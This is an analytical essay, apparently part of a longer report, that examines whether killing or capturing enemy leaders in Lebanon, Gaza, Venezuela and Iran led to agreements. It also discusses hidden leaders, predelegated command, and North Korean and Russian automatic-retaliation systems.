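Fear might push a new commander of the Guard to concede more, but only if he believed that a deal would protect him. As NBC's sources describe their case, the supporters want to put pressure on those who remain, but they do not mention what would make them safe. Trump had not decided by late November and suggested that he might wait until after the new year to take major action. Meanwhile, Iran's negotiators and the men whose approval they need could read in the news that Washington was discussing whom to kill.

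## When has a leadership strike been followed by a deal? Lebanon, Gaza and Venezuela

Supporters of killing Iran's hardliners can point to cases where an agreement followed a leadership strike. Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire two months after Israel killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah. Hamas agreed to a truce after Israel killed Yahya Sinwar and to another after it killed his brother Mohammed. In Venezuela, the vice-president began working with the United States within days of American forces seizing President Nicolás Maduro.

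| Leader lost | Successor | Agreement | Time between | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassan Nasrallah, killed 27 September 2024 | Naim Qassem | Ceasefire, 27 November 2024 | 61 days | Collapsed after 15 months |
| Yahya Sinwar, killed 16 October 2024 | Committee of five | Truce, 19 January 2025 | 95 days | Collapsed after 58 days |
| Mohammed Sinwar, killed 13 May 2025 | Izz al-Din al-Haddad | Truce, 10 October 2025 | 150 days | In force, with Israeli strikes almost daily |
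| Nicolás Maduro, captured 3 January 2026 | Delcy Rodríguez | Cooperation with Washington, mainly on oil | Days | In force, with no date for an election |

A fair count of leadership strikes would also include Iran, where three agreements have failed since April. Lebanon, Gaza and Venezuela are the advocates' best cases, but in each one the strike was not the only pressure.

### Lebanon: the demand that Hezbollah dropped

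Hezbollah began firing at Israel on 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas's attack, and its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, promised to continue until the war in Gaza stopped. He repeated the promise on 19 September 2024. Israel killed him eight days later, and within a week it also killed Hashem Safieddine, the cousin most people expected to succeed him. On 8 October 2024 Naim Qassem, then the deputy leader, backed efforts by the speaker of Lebanon's parliament to arrange a ceasefire and did not make Gaza a condition. Hezbollah chose Qassem as leader on 29 October. The ceasefire began on 27 November, while the war in Gaza went on.

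Hezbollah gave up its main war aim eleven days after the death of Nasrallah, who had set it. He had staked his reputation on achieving it, and his supporters had suffered for it for a year. Qassem could drop it without admitting that he had been wrong. Prorok's research on leaders blamed for a war would lead us to expect this of a successor. This is probably the best evidence that killing a leader can make a settlement easier.

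But Hezbollah had lost much more than Nasrallah. Israel had blown up its pagers in mid-September, and Israeli bombing on 23 September killed more than 500 people in Lebanon. The ground invasion began on 1 October, and around a million people fled their homes, many of them from the Shia towns and suburbs that support Hezbollah. By the time Qassem spoke, any leader of the group would have found the promise to Gaza very hard to keep.

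Nasrallah may also have been giving up the demand himself. Lebanon's foreign minister, Abdallah Bou Habib, told CNN a few days after the killing that Nasrallah had agreed to a 21-day truce proposed by the United States and France. Washington said it had never received such a message. Bou Habib was not a member of Hezbollah, and his government had an interest in showing that Israel had chosen bombing over a truce, so the claim is uncertain. If it is true, the strike killed a leader who was ready to stop fighting and may have delayed the ceasefire by two months.

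Israel had its own reasons to stop fighting in November. Netanyahu said he wanted to concentrate on Iran, rest and resupply the army, and leave Hamas to fight alone. Without those reasons, Israel would not have accepted Qassem's concession.

The ideal comparison for the autumn of 2024 would have the same pager attacks, bombing and invasion, but with Nasrallah surviving. Only rougher comparisons exist. In 2006, Israel and Hezbollah fought for 34 days and accepted a ceasefire with Nasrallah alive. In 2026, they fought for 45 days before a truce, with Qassem alive. Hezbollah has therefore stopped a full-scale war with Israel at least as quickly when its leader survived as when he was killed, although American pressure on Israel and Iran's talks with Washington helped bring about the 2026 truce.

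A successor who is easier to deal with two months after a strike may no longer be so after ten years. Israel killed Nasrallah's predecessor, Abbas Musawi, in 1992, and Hezbollah then grew into the region's most powerful armed group (Metz, 2026, *Israel is rapidly killing Iran's top leaders*).

### A truce that Hezbollah kept, and one it did not sign

Qassem's followers obeyed him. Hezbollah fired mortars at an Israeli position in the first week of the ceasefire and then largely held its fire for 15 months, though Israel offered little in return. Israeli troops stayed at five points inside Lebanon after the withdrawal deadline, and Israeli aircraft kept bombing. In November 2025 Israel killed Hezbollah's chief of staff, Haytham Ali Tabatabai, near Beirut, and Hezbollah still did not retaliate.

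Hezbollah's restraint may have owed as much to weakness as to discipline. The fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria in December 2024 cut its main supply route from Iran, which helps to explain why the ceasefire lasted. It can't explain why Hezbollah accepted the ceasefire, which began before Assad fell.

Hezbollah ended the calm in Lebanon on 2 March 2026 by firing rockets at Israel in support of Tehran, two days after the strike on Ali Khamenei, according to Naharnet's *Qassem calls for 'mutual security' with Israel, rejects disarmament* (2026). Killing Khamenei, the leader of Hezbollah's patron Iran, thus set off the events that ended the calm Nasrallah's killing may have helped bring about.

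Israel and the Lebanese government agreed to a ten-day truce on 16 April and extended it several times. Hezbollah, which was doing the fighting on the Lebanese side, was not a party. The war had killed more than 2,000 people in Lebanon by mid-April. By late August the toll was more than 4,300, according to Naharnet's *Qassem again rejects Lebanon-Israel deal, refuses 'surrender'* (2026). Roughly half of the deaths were therefore recorded after the truce began. Some of those people had presumably been killed earlier and found later, but the truce clearly did not stop the war. Violence fell only after the US-Iran memorandum and further agreements in June.

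One of those agreements, on 26 June, was a framework between Israel and the Lebanese government. It calls for Hezbollah to disarm, Israeli forces to leave southern Lebanon gradually and the Lebanese army to take over, starting in "pilot zones". Qassem called it illegitimate and rejected both the zones and any system for verifying them. He said he still supported the ceasefire of November 2024.

That preference makes sense for him, because the 2026 framework calls for Hezbollah to stop being an army, whereas the 2024 ceasefire called for it to stop shooting and move away from the border. The Lebanese government can legally sign such a deal, but Hezbollah has the weapons, and killing its leaders has not made its fighters obey the state. On 1 December 2026 the government sent a case against 13 people accused of smuggling explosives for Hezbollah to the court that handles national security. Four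 days of protests followed, according to *Hezbollah chief vows more protests against Lebanese government* (Bassam, Abouhassira and Alashray, 2026). Qassem promises to continue the protests "indefinitely" but says that Hezbollah has no intention of clashing with the army, according to Naharnet's *Qassem vows to continue protests against government decisions* (2026).

### Gaza: who could speak for Hamas?

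Hamas was already hard to reach before Israel killed Yahya Sinwar. When Hamas chose him to replace Ismail Haniyeh in the summer of 2024, he was hiding in Gaza, and a committee of five made the decisions that could not wait for his couriers. Iran's negotiating committee later worked in much the same way. After Israeli soldiers killed Sinwar on 16 October 2024, Hamas's committee stayed in place and led the group until July 2026, when one of its members, the chief negotiator Khalil al-Hayya, became head of the political bureau.

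American officials had called Sinwar the main obstacle to a ceasefire. If they were right, his death removed someone who could block a deal and left Hamas with leaders who could make one, which is what advocates of such strikes want. In December 2024 mediators told reporters that Hamas would let some Israeli troops stay in Gaza temporarily after the fighting stopped, an issue that had stalled the talks since the summer. The truce began on 19 January 2025.

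Other evidence suggests that Sinwar's death changed little. Two days after it, al-Hayya repeated that the hostages would come home only if Israel ended the war and withdrew. The truce that Hamas accepted three months later followed a three-stage plan that mediators had drafted in May 2024, when Sinwar and Haniyeh were both alive. By January, the ceasefire in Lebanon had also deprived Hamas of Hezbollah's help. The truce took effect the day before Donald Trump took office, after his envoy, Steve Witkoff, had pressed Netanyahu to accept it, so the inauguration explains the timing better than Sinwar's death does.

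Sinwar had also accepted a truce before. In November 2023, with every senior Hamas leader in place, the group freed more than 100 hostages during a week's pause. That is only a partial comparison, because the bargain was much smaller than one meant to end the war. A better comparison would be the talks of winter 2024–25 if Sinwar had still been alive. The closest real case is the talks of summer 2024, which failed under him, but Netanyahu had added his own conditions, so the failure can't be attributed to Sinwar alone.

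The January truce lasted 58 days. Hamas and Israel completed eight exchanges of hostages and prisoners, so the committee abroad could still get the hostages' captors to release them. The two sides then failed to agree on a second stage. Israel said Hamas was refusing to free more hostages, and Hamas said Israel was refusing to discuss ending the war. On 18 March 2025 Israel resumed its attacks, killing more than 400 people in a few hours, including Issam al-Da'alis, who ran Hamas's civil administration in Gaza.

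Mohammed Sinwar's death that May is weaker evidence that leadership strikes lead to deals. The next truce came five months later. Days before Hamas accepted the first part of Trump's plan, Sinwar's successor as military commander, Izz al-Din al-Haddad, reportedly told mediators that he opposed it, so the strike had not produced a commander more willing to make a deal. Israel's offensive in Gaza City and the outside pressure that followed the attack on Doha are better explanations for the truce.

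Al-Haddad's men did obey him. Within three days of the ceasefire, Hamas had released all 20 living hostages, its main protection against a renewed Israeli assault.

In August 2025, an Israeli strike killed the prime minister and several other ministers of Yemen's Houthis, who had been firing at Israel in support of Gaza. The Houthis kept firing for about six weeks and stopped once the Gaza truce began. Their most senior leader survived, so the strike was not a full decapitation, but the timing suggests that the war in Gaza mattered more to them than their own losses.

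### Venezuela: a president removed and a government kept

The American raid on Caracas on 3 January 2026 lasted about two and a half hours and killed dozens of Venezuelan and Cuban personnel. American forces took Maduro to New York to face drug charges. Two days later his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. Her brother Jorge remained head of the National Assembly, and the ruling party and the armed forces stayed in place.

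Trump chose to deal with Rodríguez rather than with the opposition. He said that María Corina Machado, the opposition's best-known leader, lacked the support to govern. He also told The Atlantic that if Rodríguez did not do what was right, she would pay "a very big price, probably bigger than Maduro". The implied assurance was that she could keep her office if she cooperated.

She has cooperated on most of what Washington cared about. Her government let the United States sell Venezuelan oil, opened the industry to private companies and gave Washington a large say over its finances and foreign policy. Washington lifted sanctions on the oil trade. An amnesty law followed, and by 8 March the government had released 621 political prisoners. Families and activists were still demanding more releases in December. In late August Trump announced a deal for a large American stake in the country's oil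 reserves.

A presidential election has been harder to get. In June Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said that Venezuela needed a new electoral body, according to Nederr, in *Delcy Rodríguez cede a agenda de EEUU*. On 2 September, while the US energy secretary was in Caracas to sign agreements with the oil companies Chevron and Eni, Rodríguez said that a vote would come once the country was "ready" (Guevara 2026, *Delcy Rodríguez Comments on Potential Presidential Elections in Venezuela*). Machado's return from exile by late October made the question more urgent. Rodríguez then promised a vote under a renewed electoral authority but gave no timetable, according to Martinez (2026), in *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date*. She has since called Maduro's capture the start of a transformation but has still not set a date, according to Lopez (2026), in *Maduro's Successor Calls Raid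 a New Start*.

The lack of elections is hard to call a broken promise to Washington, which did not seem to be in a hurry either. Rey Maté (2026) reports in *Sin elecciones a la vista* that eight months after the raid, the United States considered Venezuela not ready for elections. Those still waiting for Rodríguez to deliver are mainly Venezuelan voters, who were not party to the bargain.

Maduro had already offered large concessions before the raid, under the threat of an American fleet. In October 2025 news reports described an offer of a dominant American stake in Venezuelan oil, and Trump agreed in public that Maduro had offered everything. But Maduro would not offer to leave. The raid settled that point and let Washington obtain terms that had been partly available before.

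Rodríguez may also have been more willing to make a deal from the beginning. The Miami Herald reported in October 2025 that she and her brother had offered Washington a government without Maduro, though she denied the report. If it is right, the Americans had a good idea who would take over and what she would accept. Advocates of killing Iran's hardliners have no comparable information about who would succeed them or what the successors would accept. The raid also gave Rodríguez the presidency, while the strike that made Mojtaba Khamenei supreme leader injured him and killed his father.

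A proper comparison would be with a Venezuela that faced the same fleet, threats and oil tanker seizures but where Maduro stayed in office for another year. An earlier agreement suggests how he might have handled elections. In October 2023 his government promised a competitive presidential vote, and Washington eased its oil sanctions. The authorities then barred Machado from running, and Maduro claimed victory in a disputed election in July 2024. Both governments were willing to trade on oil, but Rodríguez has so far been no more forthcoming on elections than Maduro was, although she has had less than a year.

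The United States could also enforce this bargain easily. It could watch the oil leave port and send forces back to Caracas if the government stopped cooperating. Rodríguez could see each month that cooperation kept her in office. An election would end that arrangement. If she lost, she would have to rely on the next government's promise not to prosecute her, which may be one reason she has not named a date.

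### Killing commanders after the ceasefire

Israel has treated the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025 very differently, killing Hamas commanders throughout and saying that they are rebuilding the group's forces in breach of the truce. It killed Raad Saad, a senior commander, in December 2025 and al-Haddad, whose men had released the hostages, on 15 May 2026. Al-Haddad's replacement, Mohammed Odeh, lasted eleven days. Nafiz Sobaih then held the post for about six months, until an air strike on a Gaza City apartment building killed him on 6 December.

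The killings have extended beyond the top post. Liebermann and Dahman (2026), in *Israel kills senior Hamas commander in Gaza*, report that another commander died in November, two months after Israel killed his predecessor.

Sobaih was the fifth head of Hamas's military wing to die since October 2023, according to the Israeli military in Naharnet's *Israel kills Hamas military chief in Gaza* (2026). Two of the five died during roughly 22 months of full-scale war and three during 14 months of ceasefire. That is about one death every eleven months during the war and one every five months during the ceasefire, so the ceasefire has not made the post safer. The numbers are small, and Hamas's losses in the war may have left later commanders less protected.

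The truce made everyone else in Gaza much safer. Newsday's *Israel says it killed a top Hamas militant in Gaza strike* (2026) cites the Gaza Health Ministry's count of more than 74,800 dead, including more than 1,700 who died after the ceasefire. That is about 3,000 deaths a month before the truce and 120 a month since. Palestinian civilians have good reason to want the ceasefire to continue, but the leader who would have to order the fighters to hand in their weapons is in at least as much danger as before, so he has little personal reason to do it.

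Trump's ceasefire plan assured Hamas members of amnesty if they gave up their weapons and committed to peaceful coexistence, and of safe passage if they wanted to leave. Israel can argue that its strikes are consistent with that offer because they punish men who are rearming. On this view, the threat is conditional, as Schelling said it must be, because any commander who disarms will be spared.

Netanyahu and his defence minister, Israel Katz, put it differently when they announced Sobaih's death. "We will settle accounts with each and every one of them," they said of Hamas's leaders. Settling accounts means punishing people for what they have already done. Al-Haddad and Odeh helped plan the attack of 7 October 2023, and nothing they did afterwards could change that.

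A commander in Gaza has to guess whether Israel's policy is to kill only those who rearm or everyone it can. Suppose he starts by thinking the two policies are equally likely. If he is sure that all three dead commanders were rearming, he learns nothing from their deaths, because Israel would have killed them under either policy. If he thinks there was a 30 percent chance in each case that the man was not rearming, his estimate of the probability that Israel spares those who comply falls from a half to about a quarter. These numbers are invented for illustration. Only seeing a commander visibly disarm and be left alone could make him more confident in Israel's assurance, and so far there does not seem to be such a case.

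The American guarantee to Qatar that followed the Doha strike gives some protection to Hamas's political leaders abroad, who negotiate for the group, but the men in Gaza who would have to carry out a disarmament agreement have none. Al-Hayya can sign an agreement, but he may struggle to persuade them to take a risk that he does not share.

The killings have not ended the truce. *Hamas confirms killing of military commanders in Israeli airstrike* (Xinhua, 2026) reports Hamas's reply that assassinations would not change the course of the conflict, but Hamas has done little in response. *HAMAS PARALYZED*, from The Yeshiva World, an outlet hostile to Hamas, summarises a report in the Saudi daily Asharq Al-Awsat that quotes a senior figure as saying the group has no realistic option except to press the mediators. Another source said that retaliation would give Israel a reason to take more of the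 Strip. Hamas keeps the ceasefire because the alternative is worse, and it could do so without believing any Israeli promise.

Disarmament needs stronger assurances than a ceasefire, because a fighter who has handed over his rifle can't start fighting again if the other side cheats. Talks on disarming Hamas in stages as Israel withdraws stalled for months. They made some progress in December, when the head of the board overseeing the ceasefire said that an international force should enter Gaza within a month or two. Israel's cabinet approved the force but insisted that its only task would be to disarm Hamas. A new government may not offer Hamas's commanders a better assurance, since Gadi Eisenkot, who was close to replacing Netanyahu as prime minister, has promised to keep trying to destroy the group's capabilities.

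The same difficulty arose in Lebanon. Hezbollah largely held its fire for 15 months after the 2024 ceasefire, but Israel still killed its chief of staff. Hezbollah's leader, Naim Qassem, would probably refuse to disarm even if Israel had stopped its attacks, since the group has always claimed a right to its weapons. But the attacks let him credibly tell his followers that compliance did not protect them.

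### Successors who could be obeyed

In all of these cases, the strike left an organisation whose remaining leaders could give orders. Hezbollah had a deputy leader who had held the post for more than thirty years, Hamas had a committee outside Gaza and commanders inside it, and Venezuela had a vice-president backed by the army and parliament. Their followers stopped shooting, released the hostages or shipped the oil when told to.

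Advocates of the strikes could say that Israel and the United States weakened these organisations enough to make them settle but left them still able to comply. That is roughly what happened, but the attackers did not plan it in every case. Israel killed Safieddine before he could take over Hezbollah, and it tried to kill Hamas's negotiators in Doha a month before they accepted the truce. If the attacks on Hezbollah and Hamas had succeeded more fully, there might have been nobody left to accept a ceasefire.

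These successors were also easier to reach than Iran's. Qassem gives televised speeches, al-Hayya meets mediators in person and Rodríguez holds press conferences in the presidential palace. Mojtaba Khamenei inherited a far larger organisation than any of them, but even his own officials have to reach him by courier. A successor's authority is of little use to the other side unless the successor can receive offers and answer them.

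The successors accepted ceasefires, exchanges and commercial deals but resisted the steps that would cost them their power, which for Hezbollah and Hamas means disarming and for Rodríguez means an election. Iran's new leadership shows the same pattern. Killing or capturing the previous leader did not make those steps any less dangerous for the next one. Yossi Kuperwasser, a former head of research in Israeli military intelligence, defended targeted killings to Metz as a way to weaken enemies but said they were not a "cure for all problems". Mohanad Hage Ali of the Carnegie Middle East Center in Beirut told Metz that they do not work without political follow-through, which in Angola meant the amnesty for UNITA.

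## Does the threat to leaders prevent wars or make crises more dangerous?

Leaders who have never been attacked can learn from what happened to Khamenei, Nasrallah and Maduro that an enemy might find them too. Knowing this could make them more careful about starting wars. It could also lead them to hide, to let subordinates fire without asking, or to attack first, and each of these makes a crisis harder to stop.

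### The case for deterrence

The people who order a war usually run far less risk than the people who fight it. *The new art of war*, an opinion column by Kathirgugan, argues that technology has reversed this and made command the most dangerous position on the battlefield. The column suggests that leaders may be deterred from starting a war if doing so puts their own lives in acute danger. Bargaining theory partly supports this, because a leader who counts his own death among the costs of war will concede more to avoid it, as long as a deal would make him safer. Threatening one man is also more humane than threatening to bomb a city.

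The United States openly made such a threat during the 12-day war of June 2025. On 17 June Trump wrote that Washington knew where Ali Khamenei was hiding, that he was "an easy target", and that the United States would not kill him, "at least not for now". Trump also demanded unconditional surrender, which Khamenei refused on television the next day. Iran accepted a ceasefire on 24 June, after American bombers had struck its nuclear sites, but it did not agree to stop enriching uranium.

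For the next eight months Iran attacked neither Israel nor American forces, as the deterrence argument predicts. But Israel had just crippled Iran's air defences, which would have discouraged any Iranian government from attacking, however safe its leaders felt.

The evidence on whether threatening leaders wins concessions is mixed. Rudaw reports that a day after talks with Washington resumed in February 2026, Abbas Araghchi said that missiles were "never negotiable", that enrichment must continue and that Iran would hit American bases in the region if Washington attacked. After the war began, he claimed in an interview quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Iran activates its Decentralised Mosaic Defence doctrine* that a deal had been "within reach" in Geneva. He had an interest in blaming Trump, though Oman's foreign minister had also spoken of progress. Iran may have softened in private, but its public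 demands had not changed eight months after Israel killed at least 30 of its commanders.

A personal threat can deter only leaders who feel exposed, and the governments that started the 2026 war had little reason to fear for their own leaders. For such governments, being able to kill an enemy leader may make war look quicker and easier. American forces had seized Maduro eight weeks before the attack on Tehran. The law professor Stephen Holmes writes in Free Malaysia Today's *A deal with Iran requires an Iran that can make one* that Trump had repeatedly described the Venezuelan outcome as the "perfect scenario" for Iran. Nobody has shown that the success in Venezuela was decisive, but it must have made the plan to attack Iran easier to argue for.

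Research on leaders who fear their own countrymen also somewhat weakens the argument that threatening leaders deters war. The political scientists Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011) that leaders who risk a violent removal from office are more likely to start international conflicts, partly because fighting can help them survive. Going to war doesn't protect a leader from a foreign air force as it can from a coup, but the finding still shows that fear for one's life doesn't reliably produce caution.

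### Hiding and losing touch

A hunted leader's most obvious defence is to hide, as Mojtaba Khamenei has done. He communicates through couriers, which slows every exchange. IBTimes UK's *Where Is Mojtaba Khamenei Now?* quotes an unnamed US official as saying that the information Khamenei receives is always "dated". The White House would not comment, but Fox News reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio has said on the record that Iran's replies take "a little while longer".

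The delay makes silence ambiguous. If a government can be reached by telephone and doesn't answer an offer within a day, it is probably refusing or stalling. If the offer has to go through couriers, a day's silence may only reflect the time they take. Axios (2026) reported that in June 2026 Iranian negotiators would not leave for Switzerland until Khamenei publicly gave a "green light". Washington could not know at the time whether he was reluctant or just slow to reply.

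When a leader hides, the people who can still reach him also gain power. Egypt's spy chief opened a line to Ahmad Vahidi, the Revolutionary Guard's commander, who is in touch with Khamenei, according to officials cited by PBS News. Mediators using that line hear Khamenei's views through Vahidi, who has strong views of his own.

Fear of being located can prevent talks from starting. Ynet, citing Axios, reports that the United States tried to arrange secret direct talks with Iran in Iraq, with a Kurdish leader as mediator. The Iranians worried that Israeli intelligence would locate them in Erbil or on the road, and the meeting never took place.

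### Orders given in advance

A leader who may lose contact with his forces has to decide what they should do without him. He can predelegate, giving subordinates authority in advance to act if the leadership is dead or cut off. Iran combines predelegation with a dispersed command that it calls "mosaic defence". According to Small Wars Journal (2026), General Mohammad Jafari, who later commanded the Revolutionary Guard, introduced the doctrine in 2005, and it lets semi-autonomous regional units fight on without orders from above. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, quoted in RUSI's *Military briefing* (2026), said that commanders in the field would largely know how to act without instructions. He thought missile crews might be using field telephones or messengers, since the enemy would intercept radios and mobile phones.

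Iran's mosaic defence doctrine worked as intended in the first days of the war, when Iranian forces kept firing after the strike that killed Khamenei and much of the high command. In a post quoted by Business Today (2026), Araghchi wrote that mosaic defence "enables us to decide when — and how — the war will end".

Araghchi's own account of an attack on Oman suggests otherwise. Oman had mediated between Iran and the United States until the day before the war, but Iranian strikes hit its port of Duqm within two days. "What happened in Oman was not our choice," Araghchi told Al Jazeera, according to Ada Derana's *Iran FM* (2026). He said military units were now "independent and somewhat isolated" and acted on general instructions given in advance. The Soufan Center (2026), a research group, interpreted this as blaming units that the leadership could not reach directly.

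A minister can also blame isolation for an attack that his government wanted. Oman had to decide whether to believe him, and an enemy in the same position might not have believed him.

### Telling everyone to stop

Holmes argues that a dispersed force can attack without approval, but that nobody has the authority to halt its attacks. Ten days into the war, he predicted that this structure would leave Iran unable to negotiate or surrender. The ceasefire of 7 April tested his argument.

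Iranian state television broadcast a ceasefire order in the supreme leader's name about two hours after Trump announced the deal, according to Iran International's *Iran’s supreme leader orders all military units to cease fire* (2026). Iran had already warned that it would need time to get word to its units, according to The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026). Kuwait counted 28 Iranian drones that Wednesday from 8 a.m., at least nearly four hours after the broadcast. The drones severely damaged three power and desalination plants, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S., Israel and Iran agree to a two-week ceasefire but attacks resume* (2026). At about 1 p.m. a drone reportedly hit a pumping station on Saudi Arabia's main east-west oil pipeline.

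Some of this fire may have been deliberate. Iranian state television said that someone had attacked a refinery on Lavan Island after the announcement, and Iran was angry that Israel had kept bombing Lebanon. Outsiders can't tell whether a unit that keeps firing hasn't heard the order or has been told to ignore it.

Stragglers are likely when many units must each obey a stop order. Business Today's headline puts the number of autonomous Iranian units at 31. If each has a 95 percent chance of receiving and accepting the order on the first day, independently of the others, the chance that all 31 do is 0.95³¹, or about 20 percent, which leaves about an 80 percent chance that at least one is still firing.

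Whether such fire ends the truce depends on how the other side responds. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, joked that Iran should find a carrier pigeon for its remote troops. He also acknowledged that Iran's decentralised structure made its field commanders harder to reach and that further attacks might follow, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth touts ‘overwhelming victory’ in Iran as military takes backseat during ceasefire*. The Americans wanted the ceasefire, so they excused the delay, and Iran's missile forces then largely held their fire for two months. Holmes was too pessimistic about Iran's ability to stop, but a government that wanted to resume the war could have used the first morning's fire as its reason.

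### One crisis, two leaders

A hypothetical crisis shows how the delays add up. Countries A and B are close to war, though both leaders want to avoid it. One of B's coastal batteries fires on A's patrol boat without orders from the capital, and A gives B 24 hours to withdraw its batteries. In one version B's leader can use a telephone, while in the other he is in hiding and a courier takes 15 hours to reach him.

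| Hour | Leader with a telephone | Leader in hiding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The battery fires | The battery fires |
| 1 | He hears of it and orders a halt | Headquarters sends him a written report |
| 2 | A issues its ultimatum | A issues its ultimatum, and a second courier leaves |
| 3 | The foreign minister apologises in the leader's name | The foreign minister apologises but can't say what the leader wants |
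| 6 | A sees the batteries withdraw | A sees launchers scatter under standing orders |
| 16–17 | The two sides discuss compensation | He reads both messages, orders a halt and accepts the ultimatum |
| 26 | The deadline passes with A's demand met | The deadline passes without an answer |
| 31–32 | | His replies reach headquarters |

By hour 26, A has seen a shot, an apology that no one in authority has endorsed, and launchers moving as they would before an attack. It may well strike a country whose leader accepted its terms nine hours earlier. A could have avoided this by allowing more than 30 hours, twice the courier's journey time. But it would have needed to know how long the journey takes, and its generals would have objected that B's launchers were disappearing in the meantime.

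Talking by phone is also risky for the leader, because A can use the call to find him. He will answer only if he thinks A doesn't mean to kill him.

The April ceasefire shows that a hidden leader can sometimes act quickly. Television carried his order to everyone at once without revealing his location. Pakistan had been discussing a truce with Iran for days, so he or those acting for him had probably decided on a response beforehand. A hidden leader would have no prepared response to an unexpected incident such as a stray shot.

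### Striking before being struck

Fear of being killed could also make a leader attack first. A threat to leaders can therefore weaken crisis stability, a situation in which neither side gains by striking first when war seems possible.

Suppose that war costs a leader's country 0.1 of whatever is in dispute, and that he would give up 0.4 of it to escape certain death. He dies with probability 0.6 if the enemy attacks first, and 0.3 if he attacks first from a bunker. Attacking costs him 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.22, and being attacked costs him 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.34. He does better to attack if he thinks an enemy attack is more than 65 percent likely. If better surveillance raises his risk of dying in an enemy first strike from 0.6 to 0.9, the threshold falls to 48 percent.

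If hiding cuts that risk to 0.3, however, he gains nothing by going first. A hidden leader is slower to answer but under less pressure to act, so hiding makes some crises safer and others more dangerous.

Iran did not attack first in February 2026, although it faced the largest American build-up in the region in two decades. It had little chance of destroying the aircraft that threatened its leaders, so the case is weak evidence of what a better-armed state would do. It was the United States and Israel that hurried, changing the hour of their attack to catch Khamenei's morning meeting because such a gathering might not happen again.

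### North Korea's automatic strike

A nuclear state that fears losing its leader can threaten nuclear retaliation. In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law, published by state media, under which its forces will launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear weapons. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, interprets the clause as a message that killing Kim Jong Un would not disable the arsenal. The law also allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons first if it judges that an attack on important strategic targets is on the horizon.

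Kim had reason to expect an attempt on his life. South Korea has a plan called Kill Chain, which Kim named in his speech on the law, to strike the North's missiles, and possibly its leaders, before an imminent attack. In 2017, the first Trump administration privately reviewed plans to strike North Korea's leadership, according to a Bob Woodward book cited in *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law* (Smith, 2022).

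Two analysts, neither of whom claims inside knowledge, disagree about what "automatically" means. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Smith that he expected an organisational procedure, in which a senior official's confirmation that Kim was dead might release the weapons. Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence researcher, argues in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* that reading predelegation into the clause would be excessive. Lee thinks North Korea will try to build a technical system like Russia's in the long term.

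An official who has to confirm Kim's death before retaliating also has to decide whether to bring about his own death. After killing Kim, the attacker could offer to spare that official if he held fire. A machine cannot accept such an offer, which makes the threat of retaliation more believable but rules out a deal to stop it if the threat fails to prevent an attack.

In May, The News International (2026), drawing on agency reports, wrote that North Korea had changed its constitution following Khamenei's death to require a nuclear strike if a foreign enemy assassinated Kim. The translation of Article 89 in Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) has weaker wording, under which Kim "may" delegate the use of nuclear forces to a state command organisation. The mandatory language comes from the 2022 law, which North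 Korea passed more than three years before Khamenei died.

North Korea's parliament revised the constitution on 23 March 2026, about three weeks after the strike on Tehran (Cole, 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*). But the text that South Korea released in May probably combines amendments made since 2021 (38 North, 2026, *Quick Take*), so outsiders can't tell whether Article 89 was a response to the strike. 38 North thinks the article only made public a plan that had existed for years, while the Institute for the Study of War calls it the first mention of delegation. In November, North Korea posted the official text online, which confirmed Kim's stronger authority (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*).

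*North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han 2026) estimates that North Korea has roughly 60 to 100 nuclear weapons. The United States has attacked the leaders of Iran and Venezuela, which have no nuclear weapons, but not Kim Jong Un. That fits the idea that nuclear retaliation protects a leader, but Kim was also safe before North Korea adopted its law on automatic nuclear retaliation, so nobody can say how much protection the automatic clause adds.

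### Russia's Perimeter and the risk of a mistake

Russia's Perimeter system, often called the "Dead Hand" in English, dates from the Soviet era. Lee, relying on a popular article, writes that if an American first strike knocks out the leadership, a command missile launches and sends firing orders to all surviving missiles on land and at sea. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet rocket forces officer who worked on the system, told American researchers that a small crew in a bunker made the final decision, and could act only if the leadership had switched the system on in a crisis, sensors had detected nuclear explosions and contact with the high command had failed. The commander of Russia's rocket forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but Russia has not published its rules.

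Yarynich considered the system stabilising. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies can wait to see whether an attack is real instead of launching on an uncertain warning. A hidden leader gains the same advantage from being hard to kill.

The danger comes from what triggers the system. Suppose a tense month brings a 1 percent chance of a real attack on the leadership and a 2 percent chance that a power failure, jamming or a cyber intrusion looks like one. If the system fires whenever it loses contact, two out of three launches would be mistakes. By Yarynich's account, Perimeter also waits for signs of nuclear explosions, which rules out most false alarms. The North Korean clause sets no such condition. Attackers who target leaders also hack networks and disrupt telephones, as Israel did around Khamenei's compound, so even a conventional strike on one leader could look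 like the start of an attack on a nuclear command.

In *When Decapitation No Longer Matters*, a working paper from a small research company, Wu (2026) concludes that a strike on leaders reduces the attacker's risk only if retaliation depends on a human decision that the strike can interrupt. In Wu's account, killing the leader gains the attacker nothing if the state has authorised retaliation beforehand and shielded it from intervention during the crisis. Wu says a state can do this without letting machines decide anything, as long as it commits before the crisis.

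Iran comes close to a test of Wu's argument in a conventional war. Its retaliation did not depend on Khamenei's survival, but the United States and Israel killed him anyway because they hoped for political collapse and could bear the retaliation. Wu's argument is therefore more convincing for nuclear states, whose retaliation no attacker could bear. It also doesn't address how a war ends, since a force that can fire without its leader still needs someone to order it to stop.

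AI could make such commitments faster and harder to reverse. In *Computer Says, “War”*, Erskine and Miller list automated self-defence as one of two ways AI can enter decisions to use force, along with software that advises the people who decide. But there is no public evidence that the North Korean or Russian systems described here use AI.

### Retaliation in kind, real and alleged

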